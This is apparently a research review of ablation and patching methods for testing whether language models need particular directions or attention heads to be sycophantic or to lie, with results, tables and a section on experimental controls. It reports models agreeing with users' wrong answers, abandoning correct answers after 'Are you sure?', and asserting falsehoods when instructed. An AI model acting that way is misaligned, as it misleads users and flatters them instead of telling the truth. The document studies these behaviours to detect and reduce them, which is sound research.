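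It is not clear why models repair themselves, since nobody removes their parts during training. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job. In their account, the first head to do it also produces a signal that the job is done, and if that head is missing, the next one does the job instead. They also give evidence against this explanation, including that some basic heads don't seem to have any backup.

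*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many models compensate even in normal operation. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2, which is strongly negative for a space of 4,096 dimensions. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the missing direction, especially early in the network, though they caution that this effect may have a different cause.

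A trait direction extracted from a single layer can look weaker in a removal test than its strength at that layer would suggest, because the next layer may partly cancel what that layer adds. If the layer adds 3 along the direction and the next layer responds by subtracting 2, removing the 3 also stops the subtraction, so the final change is only 1.

### Signals spread over many parts

Self-repair depends on the model's computation changing in response to the removal. If the signal is already in several places, the trait can survive without any such change, because the copies the experimenter missed are still there.

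Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, give an example from GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, and it has to name Mary. To do so, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching one direction in the combined output of the attention heads in a middle layer made the model answer as if the names had come in the other order about 48% of the time. Patching a direction in any single head of that layer did so about 0% of the time, and patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time.

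The same can happen with directions. If a trait's signal has equal parts in five perpendicular directions, removing one of them still leaves 89% of the signal's length. To find out how many directions need to be removed, Wang and colleagues propose removing one, two, three and then five, and looking for the point where removing more stops helping. For refusals that come from safety training, that point came at the first direction, but the method worked less well for refusals in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, one way of choosing the directions brought little further gain after the third, yet ablation still had hardly any effect in any of four test settings. A plateau therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found all the directions, because the extra ones may be the wrong ones.

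A successful removal test doesn't identify the right set of directions either. In Qwen2.5-3B, three mathematical methods produced different directions for safety refusal, and each gave reliable control over it.

### A direction that mostly represents something else

A difference of means may contain more of some incidental property than of the trait. Suppose a model has two numbers in its residual stream. The model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2, and the second measures how formal the request is. The harmful requests in the sample happen to be formal, so refused requests average (3, 6) and accepted ones average (1, 0). The difference is (2, 6), or about (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length one, so it is mostly formality.

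Ablating the direction moves a casually worded harmful request from (3, 0) to (2.7, −0.9), and the model still refuses. It moves a formal request from (3, 6) to (0.9, −0.3), and the model complies. The direction therefore looks necessary only on prompts that resemble the original sample.

A researcher working independently measured how common such failures are in a set of experiments posted in 2026. They compared three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it, and silencing it, which means ablating the direction and checking that the behaviour becomes rarer. The directions came either from a difference of means or from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. The main results on silencing were:

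| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silences | Silences |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails (refusals rise by 3 points) | Silences |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silences | Fails |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at three of four training checkpoints |

In the post's table, the difference-of-means direction for Mistral has a detection score of 0.49, although according to the summary every direction could detect and steer its behaviour and scored at least 0.91. The score is the chance that a random example with the behaviour ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Since the Mistral direction couldn't detect refusal, it is unsurprising that removing it didn't stop the model refusing. The other three failures are more informative, because those directions had passed the usual checks and the model still turned out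 not to need them. Neither extraction method was reliably better, since the difference of means failed on Gemma-2 and succeeded on sycophancy, while logistic regression did the opposite.

The researcher attributes this to an incidental property, such as formality or sentence length. The proposed correction is to find the direction along which examples with the same label vary most, remove it from all the activations, and compute the difference of means again. In the invented model, refused requests might vary most in formality. Removing that direction leaves a difference of (2, 0), and ablating the corrected direction moves the casual request from (3, 0) to (0, 0), so the model no longer refuses. On Gemma-2, ablating the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, whereas ablating the original direction had raised it by 3.

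The correction discards part of the trait if examples with the same label differ mainly in how strongly they show it. The researcher therefore checks the cosine similarity between the original direction and the corrected one. A low value means the original was mostly incidental. The similarity was 0.12 on Mistral and 0.54 on Gemma-2, compared with at least 0.92 for refusal on Llama-3 and 1.00 for sycophancy. The procedure uses the original direction if the similarity is 0.80 or more and the corrected one otherwise. It then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it only if the behaviour falls by more than chance would explain. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, it found the 17 directions that worked and flagged the other five.

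The researcher is least confident about the threshold of 0.80, which was fitted to these same results. No case fell between about 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have led to the same 22 choices, and the experiments can't show that 0.80 is the right one. The researcher also notes that the work covers only four model families, two behaviours and linear directions, and that self-repair could restore a signal after its removal. A flag therefore means only that this procedure found no usable direction at this layer, not that none exists.

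### Activations the model never produces

False positives mostly come from edits that put the model in a state it would not reach on any real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's activations for some category lie within a distance of 1 from a central point, and two of them, measured from that point, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A patch that combines the first number of the first activation with the second number of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the category's range, though each number is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that this must eventually occur for almost any shape the activations can form, and they measured it in three common methods, including patching along a difference of means.

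An unnatural activation is harmless if its unnatural features don't affect the later layers. It becomes a problem when it switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive, because the behaviour can then change for a reason unrelated to how the model usually works. It may also cause changes that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A developer who only wants the flattery to stop may not care how the edit stops it, but the method matters to someone asking whether the model normally uses the direction.

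Zeroing a component can also produce an unusual activation, since zero may be far below even the average for frank answers. Later layers might respond to such a low value by making the model contradict the user, and the drop in agreement would look like evidence that the model needs the component to agree. Mean ablation avoids this. Rushing and Nanda found a related problem in one small model, where zeroing an attention head's output could raise the logit of the correct answer even when the head had been helping, just because the edit reduced the norm of the residual stream.

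Finally, the edit may break the model. This began to happen when Wang and colleagues removed three or more directions from Qwen2.5-3B. To avoid mistaking damage for success, they counted a removal as successful only if the model stopped refusing and its reply still made sense.

### The dispute over patching along one direction

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when an edit activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues started the debate in 2023. They describe a misleading direction as a combination of a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output, and a *dormant* one, which could affect the output but hardly varies between prompts.

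Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$. Patching a run with $x = 1$ using the value from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch seems to have found where the network stores $x$, but the third unit, which carries it, still holds 1.

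Their real case comes from GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. Patching one direction in an MLP layer cut a logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer did not reduce it. They had found the direction with an optimisation method called distributed alignment search. When they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect under a similar test. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7% in full and by 127.5% without the part that the relevant later heads ignore. (A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.) They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions exist because of the geometry and not because of anything the layer has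 learned.

Subtracting a direction can have the same problem. Makelov and colleagues changed facts that a larger GPT-2 model stated, such as where a landmark is, by subtracting the activation's component along a direction. They lengthened the direction to strengthen the effect. In the middle layers, this worked about as well as an established method for editing facts in a model's weights. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the subtraction had almost no effect. Subtraction can therefore put a new answer into a model, so a change after a removal doesn't always mean the model lost something it was using.

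Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, replied that these directions reflect how networks store information and are not illusions. Their main argument is that the test for an illusion also rules out the correct direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit really does carry $x$, but part of its direction also lies where the output weights have no effect. If the patch leaves that part out, it gives only 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

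That calculation keeps the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling the remaining part to length one makes the output 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, so the test still doesn't distinguish them. Because this small network has only one output, the two directions have the same remaining part, and the network can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, whose layers have hundreds of outputs, the test did separate the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

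Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a measure based on logit differences can exaggerate an effect, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. That warning is fair in general, but GPT-2's probabilities on this task are much further from even. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, and that three like it would change the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may do nothing more general than produce one particular word.

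The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests, since neither thinks GPT-2 keeps track of the names in the MLP layer. They differ on whether the method misled anyone or merely returned a poor score. Neither could determine how often an edit works for the wrong reason, because nobody knew what the right reason was in a real model.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by building hidden pathways into four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. These are inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an edit can activate the pathways. If a successful edit stops working when the pathways are switched off, it worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing "he" or "she".

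On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from normal activations did worse than guessing at identifying edits that rely on a hidden pathway. In all four models, these misleading edits tended to produce activations closer to normal than other edits did. A test on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect remained. This identified misleading edits well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but often poorly when only the combination of values was unusual.

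How a researcher finds the direction also makes a large difference. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through the pathways. The search selects directions by whether they change the answer, even if they do so through a hidden pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task for a search that they had barred from using the genuine signal. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary edits in the older models, but it isn't confined to artificial examples. Liu and Chen's check can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, and they tested patching and steering but not ablation.

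### Controls

No single control meets all of these problems, but each has at least one that helps:

| Problem | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Measure what later parts contribute before and after; hold the normalisation fixed | Later parts contribute more after the removal |
| Signal in several places | Remove heads or directions together | The effect keeps growing as more are removed |
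| Direction represents something incidental | Held-out prompts with different topics and wording | The effect disappears on the new prompts |
| Any edit of this size would change the behaviour | Random directions, matched for the size of the change | The random edit has a similar effect |
| General damage | Coherence and competence checks | Unrelated abilities fall too |
| Zero is not neutral | Mean ablation, using trait-free examples | The effect disappears when the mean replaces zero |
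| Dormant pathway | Patch the whole component; work in the residual stream | The direction has an effect but the whole component doesn't |
| Result holds at only one stage of training | Repeat the test at several checkpoints | The effect comes and goes |

Random directions are the most common of these controls, and they are easy to make too weak. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 64. Its component along a random direction is typically about 1, while its component along a trait direction might be 10. Ablating the random direction then changes the activation only a tenth as much, so we should expect it to do less damage. A norm-matched control corrects for this by moving the activation by 10 along the random direction. A stricter control ablates a direction for an unrelated concept along which the activation also has a component of about 10, because later layers are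 likely to use that direction but may not use a random one.

Held-out prompts need to differ from the originals in more than their exact words. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on the task with Mary and John using new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that a search trained on only a few names could overfit. For sycophancy, this could mean extracting the direction from disputes over geography and testing it on disputes over arithmetic, with users who press their point in a different style.

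Repeating the test during training is less common but useful, because the result can change between checkpoints. In the 2026 experiments on silencing, the direction from logistic regression failed on Mistral at three of four checkpoints, so someone who had tested only the other one would have reported a success. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training. A model's capacity to compensate can change too. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B 5% of the way through training, but correction had appeared in the middle layers by 21% and strengthened from then on. The same ablation could therefore have a large effect early in training and a small one later, even if the model relied on the direction just as much.

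## Does removing a direction stop sycophancy?

The clearest removal results on sycophancy come from experiments that swapped whole activations between prompts or switched off attention heads. Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions where a user suggests a wrong answer. Far fewer experiments have ablated a sycophancy direction and counted how often the assistant still agreed.

### Swapping a late layer

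Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, both alone and with the user saying they believed a particular wrong answer. When the user stated a belief, the models chose that wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

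The researchers then swapped full activations between the two versions, at layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they copied the plain activation into the run with the opinion, sycophancy in Llama "dropped 36%". When they copied the other way, it "increased to 47%".

As worded, 47% is a final rate and 36% is the size of a fall, and the other numbers support that reading. On closely related prompts, where the user also stated a level of expertise, Llama agreed with the user on 46% to 49% of questions. A fall of 36 points from about 47% leaves 11%. The patched model would match the user's answer by coincidence about 11% of the time if it got two thirds of the questions right and spread its errors evenly over three wrong options.

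However, the swap shows little about what causes the agreement. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so swapping the output of layer 32 nearly replaces the answer itself, whatever behaviour is being tested. Wang and colleagues also checked which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. They found that Llama's preference shifts towards the user's answer at about layer 19, so a swap there would have been more informative.

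### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues used their label-swapped prompt to separate the user's opinion from the choice of an answer. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers (D), helium, when the prompt contains only the question. When the user says they believe the answer is (B), hydrogen, the model answers (B). The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but labels helium (B) and hydrogen (D), so the model again answers (B), this time correctly.

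The researchers kept only questions that the model knew, meaning that it chose the correct answer and still chose it when the options' letters or texts were swapped. At least one wrong opinion from the user also had to change the model's answer, which happened for 32.8% of the questions Llama knew. If several wrong options worked, the researchers used the one with the strongest effect. Because of this selection, Llama starts at 100% sycophancy when the user gives an opinion and 100% accuracy when the user doesn't.

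Copying the last token's whole residual stream from the plain run into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a sharp effect from layer 17. When it was copied into the run with the opinion, the effect began to rise around layer 12. So in the opinion run, the last token holds something that will change the answer several layers before the model retrieves one.

Copying one head's output at a time identified the heads involved. After layer 16, the heads that mattered in one comparison also tended to matter in the other (correlation 0.85), and Chen and colleagues call the strongest of them *answer retrieval heads*. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, the *opinion heads*, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes could decode the user's suggested answer from the opinion heads' output, but were much less successful with the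 correct answer. Probes on the answer retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give.

An opinion head seems to carry a pointer to the user's answer, not the answer itself. To test this, the researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying the output of an answer retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely in the second, while copying that of an opinion head had only about a fifth of that effect. This makes sense if the opinion head's output means something like "the answer the user named", which would not refer to the same answer in a different prompt.

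### Removing the opinion heads

Patching the four strongest opinion heads in Llama with their outputs from the plain run cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more heads changed little. Sycophancy started at 100% because of how the questions were selected. If the patch worked equally well on every question that Llama knew, the share of those questions on which a wrong opinion could change its answer would still fall substantially, from 32.8% to about 4%.

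The researchers also ablated opinion heads by setting their output to zero. Removing a single head raised accuracy under the false opinion from 0% to as much as 44%, and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 percentage points. Zeroing is a blunter test than patching because it removes everything a head does, not only the part that depends on the opinion. The small loss on plain questions suggests that the model relies little on these heads to recall facts.

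More heads shared the opinion signal in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so the figure of four applies only to Llama. The heads were fairly consistent across different ways of stating an opinion. Eight of Llama's ten strongest were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and when the user proposed a different answer only after the model had given the right one. Eight were also the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest element" for hydrogen, so the heads can't simply be copying a word from the user's message.

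These heads also predate assistant training. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with no chat format and no user. The text stated a wrong answer as fact, and the model then had to complete "The answer is". When the assistant model was given matching wording, seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, but the assistant's ten strongest had more than twice the effect there that they had in the base model. The late heads had almost identical effects in both. Assistant training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to repeat an answer already stated in the text.

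It is less clear how much these heads' output depends on whose opinion it is. Wang and colleagues found that Llama agreed 45.8% of the time when an expert said "I believe", but only 35.3% when the prompt reported an expert's belief in the third person. Patching the opinion heads on both kinds of prompt would show whether they account for the difference.

### Why "Are you sure?" is different

A user can also pressure an assistant without suggesting an answer. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had the user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and studied the cases where Llama switched to a wrong one. The early heads' effects in these cases correlated at only 0.27 with their effects when the user stated an opinion, and only four of the ten strongest heads were the same. Some heads opposed the wrong answer when the user had named it but promoted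 a wrong answer when the user had only expressed doubt.

We should expect a different mechanism here, because a user who only asks "Are you sure?" hasn't named an answer for an opinion head to point to. The model has to drop its own answer and find another. Chen and colleagues propose that the additional heads suppress the original answer, since probes could read that answer from several of them after the pushback. This is weak evidence for suppression, because a head that supported the original answer would also contain it. The patching shows that these heads contribute to the switch, but it doesn't show how.

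This makes it risky to generalize about sycophancy from one kind of pressure. If someone ablated the opinion heads and tested the model only with stated opinions, sycophancy would seem to have almost disappeared, but the model might still abandon correct answers whenever a user sounded doubtful.

Models also differ in which kind of pressure affects them. Bare doubt could change the answer to 38.6% of the questions Llama-3.1-8B knew, compared with 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* compared four kinds of pushback on trivia questions the models had first answered correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern, switching 37.8% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 52.4%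 of the time when the user was upset. It was also about six times as likely as Qwen to withdraw its answer without giving another. A removal test that counts only switches would miss these withdrawals, and might record a success if the ablation merely turned switches into withdrawals.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues classify sycophancy by the assistant's behavior rather than the user's. They separate *sycophantic agreement* from *sycophantic praise* and compare both with *genuine agreement*, in which the user's claim is true.

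In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so ablating one there would also remove the other. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout the network.

Most of the evidence that the behaviours are separate comes from steering, and none of the tests removes a behaviour's own direction and then counts how often the behaviour occurs:

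| Test | Direction added or subtracted | Direction removed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and simple facts | One behaviour's | None | How often each behaviour occurs |
| Common misconceptions | One behaviour's | None | How often the model agrees |
| Detection after removal | None | One behaviour's | Whether each behaviour is still detectable |
| Steering after removal | One behaviour's | The other two behaviours' | Whether steering still works selectively |

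In the detection test, the researchers removed a behaviour's directions and then scored the remaining activation along one of them. Removing a direction guarantees a score of zero along it, whatever the model is doing, so the test was bound to stop detecting the behaviour. The finding that the other behaviours remained detectable in later layers is more informative.

The closest test to removal was subtracting the sycophantic agreement direction on common misconceptions. This lowered agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3% and genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. The effect was selective but small, even though the multiple subtracted was eight times the one used on simpler questions. The vector may have been a poor estimate of the direction, or other factors may also have made the model agree. Ablating the direction and comparing the result with that of ablating a random direction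 would help narrow down the explanation.

Many published sycophancy vectors don't separate agreement from praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that such a vector can overlap with both the agreement and praise directions, and so steer both behaviours. Ablating it might therefore lower a combined sycophancy score by making the assistant less complimentary, even though it still agrees with false claims.

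### Removing role-played modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues distinguish three modes of sycophancy by motive: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They produced each mode in Gemma-2-9B with a system prompt describing a person who agrees for that reason, then tested whether the mode's main directions were sufficient and necessary for it.

Adding the directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two figures varied enormously between situations, so their averages mean little. For the necessity test, the researchers removed the directions at the last token of one layer and measured how far the model's prediction of the next word moved. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and turned it into a score:

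$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{ablate}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{full}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\text{KL}_{\text{random}}$ is the effect of removing the same number of random directions, and $\text{KL}_{\text{full}}$ is the effect of zeroing the whole layer. No mode scored above 0.07. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents each mode redundantly and so does not depend on these particular directions.

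The scale could also explain the low scores. Zeroing a layer damages everything the model is doing, which makes the denominator large. By layer 40 of 42, the divergence between the predictions under the three modes and the neutral ones was only 0.05 to 0.11. The paper's results for groups of heads imply that zeroing a layer produces a divergence of roughly 1.6 to 3.6. From these rough figures, even an ablation that made a mode completely neutral would score only about 0.01 to 0.07. The test may therefore not distinguish a direction that the mode hardly needs from one it depends on entirely.

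Jain and colleagues also ablated 96 attention heads one at a time. Of these, 26 disrupted the warmth mode at least 1.5 times as much as the other modes, and none was selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the ten most important heads together had between 1.6% and 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a layer. Removing the top six together had a far smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, which they attribute to the heads compensating for one another. But if the heads compensate for one another, removing them together should have a larger effect than that sum, because none of them is left to compensate.

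The larger problem is that these prompts mostly produce depiction, because the model had to play the person described and speak to the people in the scene. In one scene, a doctor praises a patient called Sarah, who has doubts about her treatment, and the model writes her grateful reply. The reply shows Sarah being agreeable, not the assistant giving in to its user. Probes could also tell the modes apart without the character descriptions, when only the situation created the pressure. But the ablations used the role-play prompts, and they measured a change in the predicted next word, not whether replies became less sycophantic.

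### Looking for a direction under pushback

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* planned to test a direction for giving in but stopped before the ablation. The researchers compared activations from episodes in which a model switched to a wrong answer with activations from episodes in which it kept its answer, reading both at the last token before the second reply. In a pilot with 52 episodes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference of means looked promising, with a detection score of 0.81 (guessing gives 0.5).

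The promising score came from testing the direction on the same examples used to build it. With about 30 times as many dimensions as examples, a direction could separate the two groups by chance. When the authors tested directions on questions not used to build them, the score fell to 0.53. With the full data, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama-3.2-1B, well below the 0.70 they had required in advance. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.000 at detecting whether the user had pushed back at all, so it could find a strong direction when one existed.

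They had planned to ablate the direction only if it passed this check. It didn't, so they never ran the ablation. They found no single direction at that token that predicted giving in well enough to be worth removing. The models may still rely on several directions, on particular heads, or on something that forms only once the reply has begun. The models were also very small, and *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* found a direction that mattered in some of the eight models it tested.

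*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the negative result. It also studied models that change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and a probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B detected these reversals with 99.6% accuracy. But the labelled examples include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology in the sycophantic cases. The probe may have detected that wording, which the model has not yet written at the token where the other study took its measurement.

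Accurate detection in the residual stream did not bring much control over the behaviour. Genadi and colleagues steered each model away from sycophancy and measured how often its initially correct answers became wrong after the challenge:

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
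| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the heads worked in both models. In Llama, random directions accounted for about 9 points of the 27-point drop, so about 18 points depended on the direction. Steering the residual stream had no useful effect in Gemma, and in Llama it did no better than the random directions. The heads that Genadi and colleagues selected attended most to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement. This fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that the user's pressure affects the answer through particular heads. However, all of these interventions add a vector, so they don't test whether the reversals stop when the heads' normal signal is removed.

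### Reducing sycophancy with unrelated vectors

A vector can also reduce sycophancy when it is only weakly related to the direction that researchers extract for sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. These vectors came from the library of roles that Lu and colleagues built for the assistant axis, without any examples labelled for sycophancy. For comparison, Kelkar and colleagues built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They measured how strongly each model preferred the user's stated view on philosophical questions.

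The role vectors reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, although their cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, this overlap can't easily explain the effect, because it was zero or slightly positive. Adding a role vector therefore either didn't move the activation along the sycophancy vector or moved it slightly towards sycophancy, and the model still agreed less.

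The result for Qwen partly reflects a general sensitivity to steering. Random vectors of the same size as the role vectors lowered the preference score by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.93 for the role vectors. In the same comparison for the sycophancy vector, the figures were 1.10 for random vectors and 1.97 for the sycophancy vector, so random vectors had more than half its effect. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the models weren't endorsing claims they knew to be false. On a separate set of 16 factual claims, Qwen still answered correctly every time when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector, so these two vectors did not make it contradict everything.

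Kelkar and colleagues warn that nearly perpendicular vectors may still act through the same later mechanism. For example, a later attention head might take input from both. Without a removal test, we also can't rule out that the model uses neither vector when it agrees with someone unprompted.

### What the models were shown to need

The strongest evidence that a model needs a particular signal to be sycophantic concerns the signal that carries the user's opinion. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with a wrong suggestion depends largely on a few early heads that carry a pointer to that suggestion to the position where the answer begins. This signal may be a precondition for sycophancy rather than a tendency to defer. Chen and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, on questions the model could already answer. If patching the same heads also stopped the model from benefiting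 from a *correct* hint on a question it would otherwise get wrong, the heads would be carrying suggestions in general. This is quite likely, because the base model uses many of the same heads even though it has no user to please.

Answer selection is also necessary, but for every answer, not just sycophantic ones. Patching a late head or a final layer from the plain run can restore "helium" because the patch carries that run's answer. Removing the late heads would presumably interfere with honest answers too. The opinion heads may not carry the only signal that matters before the model chooses an answer. Pandey has found heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, and these may track whether the user's claim is true.

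The evidence that models need a trait direction is weaker. In the silencing experiments posted in 2026, ablating a difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy in Llama-3, but ablating one from logistic regression did not. Together with the capitulation direction found in some larger models, this suggests that removing a direction can stop some sycophancy in some models. These results don't show whether the direction represented the user's claim, the user's displeasure or a readiness to give in. To find out, researchers could ablate the direction, then ask the model what the user had suggested and whether the user seemed annoyed. If the model could answer both questions and still corrected the user, the ablation would have changed its response to the pressure but not its ability to recognize it. None of the head or direction studies here ran that check or tested whether the model could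 still write a convincing flatterer.

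## Does removing a direction stop lying?

Removing a signal from a lying model has rarely made it honest. In several experiments, the model became more sycophantic or less accurate, apparently because the signal had been helping it track what is true. Removal has reduced lying most clearly when a prompt told the model to lie or keep a secret, but in those cases the model may just have stopped registering the instruction.

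### Heads shared by sycophancy and judgements of truth

Pandey compared a model's attention heads across three tasks. In the first, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model only judges whether a statement is true or false. In the third, the prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should assert a wrong answer.

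For the first two tasks, Pandey measured how much each head's average output at the end of the prompt changed when the claim was wrong instead of right. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads that changed most were the same in both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so the heads can't have been responding to particular facts.

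The evidence on instructed lying is more mixed. Pandey tested it in only seven of the models, by comparing prompts that ask for a lie with prompts that ask for the truth. The overlap with sycophancy was between 25% and 74%. In Gemma-2-2B, six of 15 heads overlapped, which is 5.5 times chance but within the range of four to seven times chance found for unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment.

Better evidence comes from *path patching*, which copies only the signal that one head passes to another or to the model's output. Pandey measured the effects of 216 such connections in Gemma-2-2B, and the effects correlated at 0.97 or higher between any two of the three tasks. Results were similar in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Patching whole heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave less convincing evidence, since only three of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy were also among the 15 most important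 for judging statements.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with equally large output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing.

The rise in sycophancy suggests that these heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that this signal helps the model resist agreeing. If the heads drove sycophancy, silencing them should have reduced it. Suppose the user's opinion adds 3 to the score of "yes" relative to "no", and the error signal subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the assistant corrects the user. Without the error signal, the total is 3, and the assistant agrees. The rise is what we would expect if the signal represents an earlier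 judgement, but it fits badly with Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it.

Pandey also ablated the sycophancy direction, which comes from comparing cases where the user is wrong with cases where the user is right. This made sycophancy worse, raising agreement with users' errors from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and from 3.5% to about 30% in Llama-3.3-70B. The direction probably represents that a claim is false, as its construction would suggest.

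It is less clear why Gemma-2-2B's accuracy did not fall. If the heads carry the judgement that a claim is wrong, the model should also get worse at marking false statements as false. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. Other parts of the model may be able to judge whether a claim is wrong when the model is asked directly, but not when a user has already stated an opinion.

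A simpler possibility is that the heads push the model towards words of rejection. Pandey found that the shared direction in Gemma favours "neither", "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yup", "agreed" and "yes" at the other. Losing a push towards "no" would make the model agree with more errors, but it need not affect a task with the answers "True" and "False". If this is what happened, silencing the heads should also make the model agree more often with users who are right.

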